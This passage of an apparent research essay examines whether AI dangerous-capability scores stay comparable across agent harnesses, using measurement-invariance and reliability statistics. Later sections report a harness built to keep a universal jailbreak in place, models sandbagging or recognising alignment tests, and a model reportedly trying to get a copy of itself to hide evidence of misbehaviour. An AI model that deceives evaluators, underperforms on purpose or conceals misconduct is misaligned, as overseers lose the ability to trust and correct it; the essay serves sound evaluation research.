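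Psychometricians call this an identification problem. Strobl and colleagues explain that the ability scale in the Rasch model, a widely used model of this form, has no natural zero point, so analysts have to fix one by assumption. To compare two groups, analysts usually choose some "anchor" questions and assume that each is equally hard for both groups. They then count any common difference on the anchors as a difference in ability, and any further difference on another question as DIF. In a real test, they can't check from the answers whether they chose the right anchors.

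If a school allows calculators in a mathematics exam and every pupil's score rises by ten points, the scores alone don't show whether the exam now overstates ability. It does if the exam is meant to test mental arithmetic. But if the exam is meant to predict how well pupils will handle calculations at work, where they will have calculators, the old exam understated their ability.

Evaluators have to make the same kind of choice about harnesses. On the weights reading of a threshold, *θ* can't change when the harness does, so the whole shift in scores comes from the change in measuring conditions. On the system reading, the shift is a real gain. On the actor reading, whether it is a real gain depends on which harness is closer to the one the actor would use.

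Evidence other than the scores can rule out some explanations for a score difference. Liu's correction of the airline scores is one example, because any sensible definition of ability would include a correct booking even if nobody graded it. If a harness raised scores on a public hacking test but not on new tasks of the same kind, the likely cause would be a leaked answer or a hint in the prompt. But after correcting these errors, evaluators still have to decide whether help from the harness counts.

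The choice of anchors can also lead to strange conclusions when a harness changes only some tasks. Many methods assume that most questions are free of DIF. Suppose an evaluator turns on compaction, and 60 long tasks become easier by 1.0 while 40 short ones don't change. A method based on that assumption would use the long tasks as anchors, so its results would show that every system had gained 1.0 in ability and that the short tasks had become harder. Strobl and colleagues propose a way to find the alignment that puts most of the DIF in a few questions, but in this example it would also align on the long tasks.

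An evaluator who knows how the harness works would reject that conclusion, since compaction does nothing in a run too short to trigger it, which makes the short tasks the natural anchors. Evaluators of AI models have an advantage here over developers of human exams, who seldom know so precisely why a question is harder for one group. But a feature that affects every task, such as a clearer error message, leaves no unaffected tasks to serve as anchors.

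### How testing models differs from testing people

Researchers usually study invariance by comparing groups of different people, such as German and American survey respondents. The groups may differ in the attribute being measured, so researchers have to separate that difference from any bias in the questions. They can't test the same person with both upbringings. They could give one person two versions of an exam, but people get tired and remember the questions.

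An evaluator can run identical weights in every harness, as many times as the budget allows, and each run can start with no memory of the others. This ensures that the test takers in different harnesses are comparable. Sühr and colleagues point out that evaluators can also intervene directly, for instance by reordering the answers to a question and giving it to the same model again. In a harness, they can switch off one feature and leave everything else unchanged.

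But running the same models in every condition doesn't remove the identification problem. Dhar and colleagues ran the same models across languages and still describe matching on latent ability as "ill-defined" in their setting, because the language affects a model's overall performance. They used the questions whose difficulty ranks were most stable across languages as anchors, so they counted any change common to all the questions as a general effect of the language. A harness study using the same method could find tasks whose difficulty changes unusually between harnesses, but it would treat a uniform shift of 1.0 as a general difference between harnesses without establishing what the shift means.

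Models are also worse test subjects than people in some ways. There are few of them, and only a handful are near a dangerous-capability threshold at any time. Bulut cites a warning that 30 test takers are too few to estimate the properties of test questions well. Dhar and colleagues had about 100 models partly because they used small ones, whose results may not generalize well to frontier models.

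Many models are also related. Sühr and colleagues note that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a small number of base models. Treating them all as independent would be like surveying a few large families and reporting the result as a national sample. It also isn't clear what the population of models is, or how anyone would draw a representative sample from it. A result that holds for this year's leading models could fail for next year's, particularly if developers change how they train models to use tools.

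The most serious difference is that a developer may train a model in a particular harness, which could raise its hacking score there and nowhere else. A pupil who has practised only with past papers may likewise do better on the usual exam than on an equally hard one with a new format. Sühr and colleagues make a related point about MMLU, a general-knowledge test with many more questions on law than on chemistry. Extra training in law could raise a model's average without making it generally more intelligent, so they argue that nobody can assume MMLU measures the same thing in every model.

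The results from *PolyWorkBench* fit this explanation without proving it. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both did best in Anthropic's Claude Code and worst in OpenAI's Codex. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from neither company, also did best in Claude Code, so that harness may simply suit this test. An older example from Bulut's data looks more like a mismatch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in an agent from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o scored only 26% in the same agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses.

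One possible remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. Sühr and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on the test task so that all of them are equally familiar with it, and evaluators could train them in the harness in the same way. This would be expensive, and the trained models would no longer be the ones the developer plans to release. It would also be wrong for some purposes. If a model is unusually dangerous in a harness that anyone can download, an attacker can use that capability even if it came from practice.

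### Is invariance worth worrying about?

Some social scientists think researchers place too much weight on invariance. The political scientist Christian Welzel and his colleagues argued this in *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem with Misconceived Causes* (2021). They compare countries using an index of "emancipative values", which covers support for personal freedom and equality, and this index does badly on standard tests of invariance. Rudnev and a colleague tried to test a related index, and he reported in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016) that there was so much non-invariance that the statistical models failed to converge.

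*Against the Mainstream* (Welzel and colleagues, 2023), a reply to two groups of critics, argues that the usual tests for invariance produce false alarms when groups have very different averages on a scale with fixed ends. If almost everyone in a country chooses the highest answers, the answers vary little, so the correlations between questions are weak. The estimated loadings for that country are then low, although the questions may mean the same thing there as elsewhere. Welzel and colleagues would judge an index by how well it predicts what it should predict, and they find that the non-invariance in their index does no harm by that standard.

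Test scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a harness that helps two models equally on the logit scale can still narrow the percentage gap between them. In the A and B example, an equal shift of 1.0 cut the gap from 20 points to 15, and a shift of 4.0 would give scores of 97% and 99%. An evaluator who looked only at percentages could mistake this for a model-by-harness interaction. Results near the limits, such as GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, are therefore of little use for judging whether a test is invariant. But a ceiling can't explain why Opus gained 1.6 on the logit scale from a change of harness that did almost nothing for GLM.

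Judging a test by its predictions is also attractive in principle. If models that scored higher in a plain harness consistently did better when experts used them against real systems, the test would be useful even if it failed every check for invariance. An evaluator could also drop the idea of latent ability and treat the score as a summary of particular achievements, as a price index summarises particular prices. "This system solved 61 of these 100 tasks" is true whether or not the tasks reflect a common ability.

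Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied in 2022 that prediction can't replace invariance, because researchers who correlate an index with other facts about countries already assume that the index values are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues, in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, agree with Welzel that a narrow use of the standard tests can mislead, but they don't accept that good predictions show that a measure is unbiased. Bias in an index can itself create a correlation that looks like confirmation. For example, if evaluators had tested older models in a plain harness and newer ones in a better harness, the scores would correlate with anything else that had risen over the same period, such as reported cyberattacks, even if the models had not improved.

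For capability thresholds, the critics have the stronger argument. A correlation ignores any constant added to all the scores, but that constant can decide which side of a line a model is on. On the logit scale, scores from harness 1 and from harness 2 with the equal shift would predict real-world success equally well, yet A is below the line in one and above it in the other. It is also hard to check how well scores predict the harms that thresholds are meant to prevent, because those harms have mostly not happened. Evaluators would have to rely on substitutes such as expert-led exercises, which also depend on a harness. Welzel's approach is better suited to tracking progress over time or ranking models that are far apart.

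Welzel's side is still right that a failed test of invariance is a poor reason to discard data. Exam designers usually respond to DIF by rewriting or removing the question. On a hacking test, the long tasks that most resemble a real attack may also depend most on the harness, so removing them would make the test more invariant but less relevant to the threshold.

A better response may be to look for the cause. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* argues that researchers who find non-invariance should ask what produced it, and proposes drawing the possible causes as a diagram before deciding how to analyse the data. Survey researchers often have to infer those causes from answers they have already collected, but evaluators can turn compaction on and off and see which tasks' scores change. If only the scores on long tasks change, compaction explains that part of the gap, and evaluators can move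 on to the more useful question of whether the people they worry about would have compaction too. Most of them would, since public harnesses such as Codex already include it.

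## How can this be tested, and what have tests found?

Switching compaction on and off shows how one feature affects one model's score. To find out whether they can compare scores from different harnesses, evaluators need a crossed design, in which every model attempts every task in every harness with the same budget and grader. With eight models, four harnesses, 100 tasks and five runs of each combination, this design requires 16,000 runs.

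More runs can't make up for too few tasks, because the choice of tasks and the luck of each run are separate sources of error, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. But an evaluator who runs each combination of model, harness and task only once can't tell whether a failure was bad luck or a real problem with that combination.

### Comparing equations

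The evaluator then fits a series of equations to the results. Each predicts the logit of success, and each after the first adds a term to the previous one. All of them let models differ in overall ability and in which tasks are easy for them.

| Term added | What the equation allows | What follows for a 50% line if this equation fits best |
|---|---|---|
| None | The harness makes no difference | The same line works in every harness |
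| Harness | A harness helps every model equally on every task | The line has to move by a constant |
| Task by harness | Some tasks change more than others | The adjustment depends on the choice of tasks |
| Model by harness | Some models gain more than others | No single adjustment suits every model |

Adding a term never makes an equation fit the same data worse, so the evaluator has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. A likelihood ratio test does this by comparing the probability that each equation gives to the observed results. The evaluator can also leave out some results and see which equation predicts them best. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) used the second method to choose among eight equations for dividing agents' success between the model and the harness. The paper warns that this division is "not uniquely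 determined", because it depends on which combinations of factors the equations include.

An evaluator may also want to know which tasks changed. Comparing three harnesses with a baseline on 100 tasks produces 300 task-by-harness terms, and about 15 of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Dhar and colleagues, in their study of translated tests, used a correction that limits the expected share of findings that are false to 5%. The same correction would work for harnesses.

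Bulut ran likelihood ratio tests on two coding leaderboards. The SWE-bench Verified tests used 35 runs, in which every model appeared in at least two harnesses and every harness had at least two models. Removing the model-by-harness term, which lets a harness's effect differ between models, significantly worsened the fit, with a test statistic of 184.9 against a 5% significance threshold of 3.84. Removing the common harness shift, which is the same for every model, did not, with a statistic of 2.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the corresponding statistics were 181.2 and 15.3.

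These numbers measure the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut attributed 14% of the variation in ability to the common harness shift and only 5% to the interaction between model and harness. Each run covered 500 tasks, so even a small difference between runs is easy to detect. But Bulut had only ten harnesses from which to estimate the common shift, so its share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Bulut's equations also had no task-by-harness term, so they could not show whether the harness affected some tasks more than others.

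### What can go wrong

A crossed design can test every model in every harness and still be too small to separate an interaction from chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* ran three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks, once each. All three models scored lowest in ReAct, which looks like a common shift. In a harness with worked examples in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 grew from one task to three. Chance could easily explain this apparent interaction.

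Bulut used simulated leaderboards with 15 models and six harnesses to test how well the method recovers effects of known size. When interactions between models and harnesses were small, the estimated model effects had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ones. The method was less accurate when interactions were large, which is when the choice of harness matters most for comparing models. The correlation for model effects then fell to between 0.82 and 0.84, and the correlation for harness effects fell as low as 0.57.

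Scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about whether the harness matters, as in other checks for invariance. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) compared four system prompts, which it treated as harnesses, on measures of how models handle unclear requests. One behaviour appeared in none of a model's 60 transcripts, so the usual test for a difference between harnesses gave no result. A hacking test that is too hard could cause the same problem, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the harness doesn't matter.

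A score wrongly recorded as zero can distort results even more. Bulut found two SWE-bench files whose task results contradicted the reported scores. One marked every task as unsolved, although the run's reported score was 69.6%. Including the two files would have increased the estimated variation from model-by-harness pairs more than fivefold.

Refusals are also hard to score, because a model that declines to attack a server hasn't shown whether it could. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. It scores 30% if refusals count as failures, 50% if the evaluator drops them and 70% if they count as successes. If one harness's prompt describes the task as an authorised security test, the model may refuse less often with that harness, and the evaluator could mistake the change in willingness for a change in ability.

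To handle runs in which the agent never makes a genuine attempt, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates whether the agent tried from how well it did when it tried. Dropping the runs without a genuine attempt selects results by their outcome and can bias the estimate, so the paper reports its figures with and without them. A better approach for dangerous-capability tests is to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, as OpenAI's framework already requires.

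Public leaderboards also leave many combinations of model and harness untested. Of the 111 models in Bulut's full SWE-bench data, 93 appeared in only one harness. If a harness has run only one model, nobody can separate the harness's effect on the score from the model's. Bulut therefore repeatedly removed models that appeared in only one harness and harnesses that had only one model, until no such cases remained. This reduced 166 runs to 35, and the share of variation attributed to harnesses fell from 38% to 14%. Developers also choose which harness to submit with each model, so even the remaining runs are not a random sample of combinations.

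### How far would a score persist?

An evaluator who knows that harnesses affect scores still has to work out how far to trust a particular score. One way to do this is with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. The evaluator treats the tasks and harnesses in a test as samples from larger sets, and estimates how much the result would change with different samples. This involves dividing the variation in scores into parts that come from models, tasks, harnesses and their combinations. The evaluator then counts the parts relevant to a given claim as signal and the parts that could distort it as error.

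In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Michael Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to 22 benchmarks. Nine came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from Harbor Index, a collection of difficult agent tasks. The paper's main results concern the nine leaderboard benchmarks, on which 54 models in 13 harnesses made 29,923 attempts.

Rankings of fixed pairs of a model and a harness had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Rankings of the models themselves, based on the same attempts, had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. A harness that suits its model is a real advantage for a company buying a finished coding agent, but it is a source of error if the company wants to know which model is better in general.

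Let V(M) be the variation between models, V(T) the variation in how hard tasks are, and V(H) the variation between harnesses that affects all models equally. V(MT), V(MH) and V(TH) are the variation from particular combinations, such as a model that does unusually well in one harness. V(E) is everything left over, including luck. For a test with *n* tasks and *k* harnesses, the formulas are:

ranking reliability = V(M) / [V(M) + V(MT)/*n* + V(MH)/*k* + V(E)/(*nk*)]

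absolute reliability = V(M) / [V(M) + (V(T) + V(MT))/*n* + (V(H) + V(MH))/*k* + (V(TH) + V(E))/(*nk*)]

The absolute formula has everything in the ranking formula plus V(T), V(H) and V(TH). A ranking can ignore these because they affect all the models alike. To see this for the harness, leave tasks and luck aside and write the scores of models A and B in the same harness as

*X*(A) = *a* + *s* + *i*(A)

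*X*(B) = *b* + *s* + *i*(B)

Here *a* and *b* are the models' average scores over all harnesses, *s* is the shift that this harness gives every model, and *i* is any further gain or loss for one model alone. A ranking depends on the difference between the scores, while a threshold decision depends on the difference between one score and a fixed cut-off *c*:

*X*(A) − *X*(B) = (*a* − *b*) + *i*(A) − *i*(B)

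*X*(A) − *c* = (*a* − *c*) + *s* + *i*(A)

Adding the same shift *s* to every model's score doesn't change their ranking, but it can change which models cross the threshold. In the earlier two-model example, the equal shift left the order unchanged but moved A over the 50% line. Absolute reliability can never be higher than ranking reliability, because its formula has the same numerator and a denominator at least as large.

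The shift cancels only if both models ran in the same harness. On a leaderboard where each developer chooses its own harness, *s* differs between models and distorts the ranking too.

The formulas also show the limits of adding tasks. As *n* grows, every term divided by *n* shrinks towards zero, but V(MH)/*k* remains in the ranking formula and (V(H) + V(MH))/*k* in the absolute one. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited extra tasks would raise the ranking reliability of models by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

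*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found the same pattern in attempts to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model represents that it is being tested. The models' ranking changed with the prompt, so averaging over more prompts could fix the comparison, but adding test items could not.

Hardy and colleagues' estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. They also estimated how closely the model rankings from two randomly chosen harnesses would match. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Most benchmarks paired a general-purpose harness with specialised ones, so the harnesses probably differed more than two of the same type would.

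### A worked case

The two kinds of reliability can be far apart on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task software test with some of the largest gaps between harnesses. Hardy and colleagues estimated the parts of the variation in several ways. The table gives each part's share of the total, as estimated by two linear models of the raw pass-or-fail outcomes.

| Source of variation | Bayesian estimate | Non-Bayesian estimate |
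|---|---|---|
| Model, V(M) | 0.027 | 0.056 |
| Task, V(T) | 0.070 | 0.153 |
| Harness, V(H) | 0.645 | 0.246 |
| Model by task, V(MT) | 0.039 | 0.089 |
| Model by harness, V(MH) | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Task by harness, V(TH) | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Everything else, V(E) | 0.149 | 0.331 |

With the Bayesian estimates, 50 tasks and one harness, the formulas give:

ranking reliability = 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.039/50 + 0.036 + 0.149/50) ≈ 0.40

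absolute reliability = 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.109/50 + 0.681 + 0.183/50) ≈ 0.04

Nearly all of the difference comes from V(H), which is about 24 times as large as the variation between models. Running unlimited tasks in a single harness would leave absolute reliability at 0.04. Averaging scores over ten harnesses would raise it to about 0.28.

(Hardy and colleagues' main ranking figure for this test is 0.54, because they calculated it on the logit scale.)

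The non-Bayesian estimates rank the results in the same order but give very different values. The last row of the next table uses Hardy and colleagues' formula for a fixed model-harness pair, which counts all differences between harnesses as signal.

| Reliability with 50 tasks | Bayesian | Non-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of models, one harness | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Ranking of models, ten harnesses | 0.85 | 0.87 |
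| Absolute score of a model, one harness | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Absolute score of a model, ten harnesses | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Absolute score of a fixed pair | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The choice of method heavily affects the absolute figures but barely affects the ranking figures, which don't include V(H). Two harnesses provide very little information about how much harnesses vary in general. A Bayesian estimate combines the data with a prior, a range of values considered plausible in advance. The prior allowed the standard deviation between harnesses to be 2.5 or more, although pass-or-fail outcomes can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. With data from only two harnesses to correct it, this prior probably made the estimate of V(H) too large.

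The non-Bayesian method can instead underestimate the harness share. It put the share at zero on both AssistantBench and Online-Mind2Web, while the Bayesian method put it at 38% and 27%, respectively. So neither 0.04 nor 0.15 is a trustworthy estimate for this test.

The data also include only two models that ran in both harnesses, since there are 24 models and 26 model-harness pairs. For the other models, a difference between harnesses could just as well be a difference between models. Kapoor and colleagues reported 12 comparisons between the two harnesses, so some overlap may have been lost because Hardy and colleagues counted each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model.

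Absolute reliability was lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks, and close to zero on several. Hardy and colleagues treat their absolute figures as illustrative and conclude that these benchmarks have too little signal for any reliable absolute scoring.

But the last row of the table shows that a score can be very reliable if the claim is only about the tested system. If the total variation is close to 0.25, the maximum for a pass-or-fail outcome, the non-Bayesian estimates imply a standard error of about 6 points for a model in a fixed harness. The standard error rises to about 28 points when the same score is used to estimate the model's average over similar harnesses. Most of the uncertainty in a threshold decision then comes from applying the score to harnesses that the evaluator didn't test.

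### Do other data give a better result?

Bulut's figures look much more encouraging. In the overlapping SWE-bench Verified runs, models accounted for 81% of the variation in ability. With unlimited tasks and one harness, Bulut's breakdown of that variation would give a ranking reliability of about 0.94 and an absolute reliability of 0.81, on the logit scale. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they would be about 0.96 and 0.88.

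This is partly because reliability depends on which models are compared. Bulut's full SWE-bench data run from October 2023 to September 2026, with scores from 0.4% to 79.2%. When models' scores are closer together, V(M) shrinks and the same harness differences matter more. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the top entries on SWE-bench Verified all solved the same 285 of its 500 tasks and failed the same 51. Changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 29.8 points, more than the spread of the top 30 entries.

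A high absolute reliability coefficient also doesn't guarantee a precise score for a model near a cut-off. Bulut's SWE-bench estimates imply that a model's ability varies between harnesses with a standard deviation of about 1.1 on the logit scale. If a model solves a task half the time in an average harness, a harness one standard deviation better or worse would change its chance of success to 75% or 25%. Including much weaker models in the data raises the reliability coefficient but doesn't reduce this error. Evaluators should therefore report the standard error near the cut-off as well as the coefficient.

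### Tests of dangerous capabilities

No published study appears to have estimated the absolute reliability of a dangerous-capability test across harnesses. Hardy and colleagues' Harbor data included CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, but it had only two tasks, and their minimum was three.

The closest published case is a joint exercise by government AI institutes. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two unnamed open-source models, labelled E and F, on the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench and the 79 in InterCode. The testers ran each task ten times under a standard setup, then changed one thing at a time, such as the prompt, the available tools, the token limit or the temperature.

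They analysed the results with *HiBayES*, software from UK AISI that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) designed for tests with several levels, such as tasks within benchmarks. The testers compared a range of equations and chose one with terms for tokens, tools, prompts and temperature, and an interaction between model and temperature. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool had a significant effect. Higher temperatures made model E worse and had no clear effect on model F, though F also had other settings that limited the randomness of its output.

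When the testers removed the Python tool, hacking scores fell only slightly, which is some evidence that small changes to a harness can leave scores nearly the same. However, Python itself remained installed, so the models could still run it from the command line. They also used far more tokens on InterCode, about 13 times as many for model E and 120 times as many for model F. With a tighter token budget, the same change could have caused many more failures.

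The models also solved at most about 10% of the Cybench tasks, so a worse harness could not have lowered the score much. The testers changed one setting at a time, so they could not see whether a change would matter more when combined with another. Two models are too few to estimate V(M) well enough for a useful reliability coefficient.

Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about success rates fell over the first five runs of each task and then levelled off, so a larger study could spend its money on more tasks, models and harnesses instead of ten runs of each task.

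A proper analysis of a hacking test would need a dozen or more models, including several close to the threshold, and enough tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible for them. Evaluators would have to run most combinations of model and harness and publish the result of every attempt, along with the harness version, the budget and whether the model refused. Bulut suggests running every new model in one reference harness and a few strong models in every new harness, which would connect the results without requiring every combination.

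Long tasks would be the most expensive part. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, testing five models in four harnesses, with five runs of each combination, would cost $16,800 for this one task. Short exercises are much cheaper, but harnesses may affect them differently because features such as compaction help only on long runs.

Evaluators would also have to decide which harnesses to sample. With 50 tasks and the variation in the worked case, reaching an absolute reliability of 0.8 would take about 34 harnesses by the non-Bayesian estimates and about 150 by the Bayesian ones. Evaluators are unlikely to test that many, so it would be more practical to limit the claim to harnesses that a particular kind of attacker could plausibly use. If these differ less from one another than a general-purpose agent differs from a specialised one, V(H) will be smaller, and a few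 harnesses may be enough.

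## What does a score from the strongest harness show?

An evaluator who can't test dozens of harnesses could instead report an elicitation-maximized score, the result under the strongest harness and largest budget the evaluator could credibly assemble. The argument for reporting this score is that the risk from a model depends on what capable people could get it to do, some of which won't show up in tests with a weak harness. The best result anyone has found is therefore the safest guide to whether the model has reached a threshold.

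People who misuse a model can choose their harness and use a model to help build it. While testing GPT-5.5's safeguards, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a pattern of text that gets past a model's refusals on many requests. They used Codex to build a custom harness that inserted the pattern and kept it in place from turn to turn. OpenAI cites this as a reason to match tests to attackers' resources, but also warns that too large a budget can make a problem look worse than it is. The argument is about capable attackers, who still have limited time and money.

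There is also plenty of evidence that a weak harness can hide ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an early example from hacking. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of software flaw). In a new harness from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

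The conclusion is harder to defend, because the best result can miss abilities that nobody has drawn out and can include successes that come more from the harness, luck or cheating than from the model.

### What successes and failures prove

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found everything the model can do.

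Even a lower bound holds only for certain people. Let *T* be the set of harnesses that the evaluators tried and, as before, let *H*ₐ(*t*) be the set that attacker *a* could find or build by date *t*. With the same budget,

max *q*(*w*, *h*, *b*) for *h* in *T* ≤ max *q*(*w*, *h*, *b*) for *h* in *H*ₐ(*t*)

as long as the attacker could obtain every harness in *T*. If the best harness contains private tools, its score may be higher than anything the attacker could achieve. Evaluators who want to show that an attacker is dangerous should therefore use a harness the attacker could have. To argue that the attacker is not dangerous, they need one at least as good as the attacker's best. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators could gain this advantage by testing a version of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. They would lose the advantage if someone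 stole the weights.

Failures can still be evidence, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much. Kaur writes about harmful outputs, but the calculation also works for abilities. Suppose a testing campaign succeeds with probability *u* against a model that has the ability and *v* against a model that lacks it. (The second probability may not be zero, because answers can leak and graders can make mistakes.) If *n* independent campaigns all fail, the evaluator should multiply the odds that the model has the ability by

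[(1 − *u*)/(1 − *v*)]ⁿ

With *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds by nine. With *v* = 0.85, it reduces them by only a third, because the campaign would fail almost as often with a model that has the ability as with one that lacks it.

How many failures are enough depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one. If it would be 100 times as bad, and the odds that the model is dangerous start out even, the evaluator needs enough failures to divide those odds by at least 100. At the better pair of rates, the evaluator would need three failed campaigns, because two divide the odds by only 81 and three divide them by 729.

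To estimate *u*, evaluators need a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. They run the same campaign on it and record how often they find the ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. Kaur also warns against counting each prompt as a separate trial, because an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each informed by the last answer, has run one campaign.

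Three teams whose harnesses all lack a debugger may fail for the same reason, so their failures are not independent. If the control model trained in the evaluators' harness and the new model did not, the campaign will find the ability more easily in the control than in the new model, and *u* will be too high. Repeated failures in varied harnesses that reliably find the ability in a good control deserve more weight than Barnett and Thiergart allow, though they are right that no number of failures proves an ability is absent.

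### Human attackers and models that hold back

How much evaluators can learn from a strong harness also depends on whether the danger comes from a human adversary or from the model itself. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two aims of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model, for instance by building a harness for it or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might behave if something in real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not.

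Redwood Research compares the labour and skill of human adversaries with those of a red team, a group that plays the part of the attacker. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people than all the likely lone-wolf terrorists combined, and more skill per person. The comparison is much harder for a state, partly because information about what states can do is classified, as Barnett and Thiergart point out.

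No red team can match everything the research community will invent over several years. Redwood Research proposes testing the model under present conditions and repeating the tests as harnesses improve, but this works only while the developer controls the weights.

A better harness doesn't solve sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, because it gives the model better tools but no reason to use them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that the evaluator's power to tell models apart limits detection, so improving the evaluator can help but pushing the model harder doesn't. Anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating.

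Redwood Research thought that the models of its time were barely capable of the reasoning that sandbagging requires, but this is less reassuring now. In a test OpenAI describes, the outside evaluator Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its deployment or cause developers to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. METR (2026) also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this conduct was overt enough for OpenAI to catch.

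When a model may be hiding an ability, fine-tuning is more useful than a better harness because training penalises the model for performing badly. Redwood Research explains that fine-tuning can still fail if human experts can't demonstrate a strategy that suits the model better than it suits people, or if too few demonstrations are available. Evaluators can test their method on a model trained to hide an ability, such as one that performs well only when the prompt contains a password. If fine-tuning recovers the ability without the password, the method works on that kind of concealment, but a model that learned to underperform in some other way might be harder to correct.

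### Does the harness reveal an ability or supply it?

A strong harness might also do the task itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes an extreme case in ComtradeBench, a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. An agent must fetch every page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records. In the original harness, fixed code did all of this. Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

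The grader was also flawed because it checked the submission's format and the agent's description of its own work, but not the records. A set of invented records therefore scored the same as the correct set.

The researchers then gave the decisions back to the models and compared each submission with the true records. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.974 out of 1, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored zero. Testing seven models on one task showed that both changes were necessary. In the original harness, all seven submitted identical data, so a better grader could not tell them apart. When only the harness changed, the old grader gave Llama 0.523 for submissions that were entirely wrong.

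Removing the harness's help also distorted the results. Llama fetched about 83% of the rows when the harness wrote the final file, but submitted an empty set when it had to write out the records itself. Its score of zero therefore doesn't show that it handled the unreliable service badly.

The paper proposes a condition for interpreting scores. Let *D*(claimed) be the decisions that a test claims to measure and *D*(model) those that the harness leaves to the model. The score can support a claim about the model's ability only if

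*D*(claimed) ⊆ *D*(model)

meaning that the model makes every decision the test claims to measure. If it doesn't, the evaluator can either return the missing decisions to the model or relabel the score as the performance of the whole system. A hacking test that claims to measure planning, for instance, fails the condition if the harness contains the plan.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction between training that raises the probability of behaviour a model can already reach and training that extends what it can reach. Some harness features are easy to classify this way. Prompting a model to continue after it stops early reveals an ability, while providing a finished exploit supplies one. A debugger is harder to classify because it provides information the model could not otherwise get, but the model must be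 able to use that information.

However, an attacker's harness may make those decisions too. If a public harness contains a good plan for attacking company networks, an attack that uses the plan does the same harm whether or not the model could have written it. The system's score therefore seems to be the relevant one on the actor reading of a threshold.

But the evaluator still needs to know what the model adds. If a script can score 96.8 without a model, an attacker gains only 0.7 points by using a leading one, and restricting that model would prevent very little harm. A simple check is to run the strongest harness again with no model, or with a weak model *w*₀ that anyone can already download, and calculate

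*q*(*w*, *h*, *b*) − *q*(*w*₀, *h*, *b*)

The test has to be hard enough that the weaker system doesn't also score close to 100%. If the difference in scores is still small, most of the danger comes from the harness, and safeguards on the new model are the wrong remedy. This comparison also suits thresholds for how much a model helps someone, which already need a baseline without the model.

### Picking the best of several results

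Reporting the highest score from several harnesses tends to overstate what the winning harness can do, because its score is likely to have benefited from luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If *K* harnesses are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score is too high by *σκ* on average, where *σ* is the standard error of each score and *κ* is the expected maximum of *K* random draws from a standard normal distribution. This is a special case of a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026).

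Suppose an evaluator tries five equally good harnesses on 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% in all of them. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7.1 points, and *κ* for five draws is about 1.16, so the highest score should exceed the true rate by about 8 points on average. If the indicative threshold were 55%, the score from a single harness would exceed it 24% of the time, and the highest of five scores would exceed it 75% of the time.

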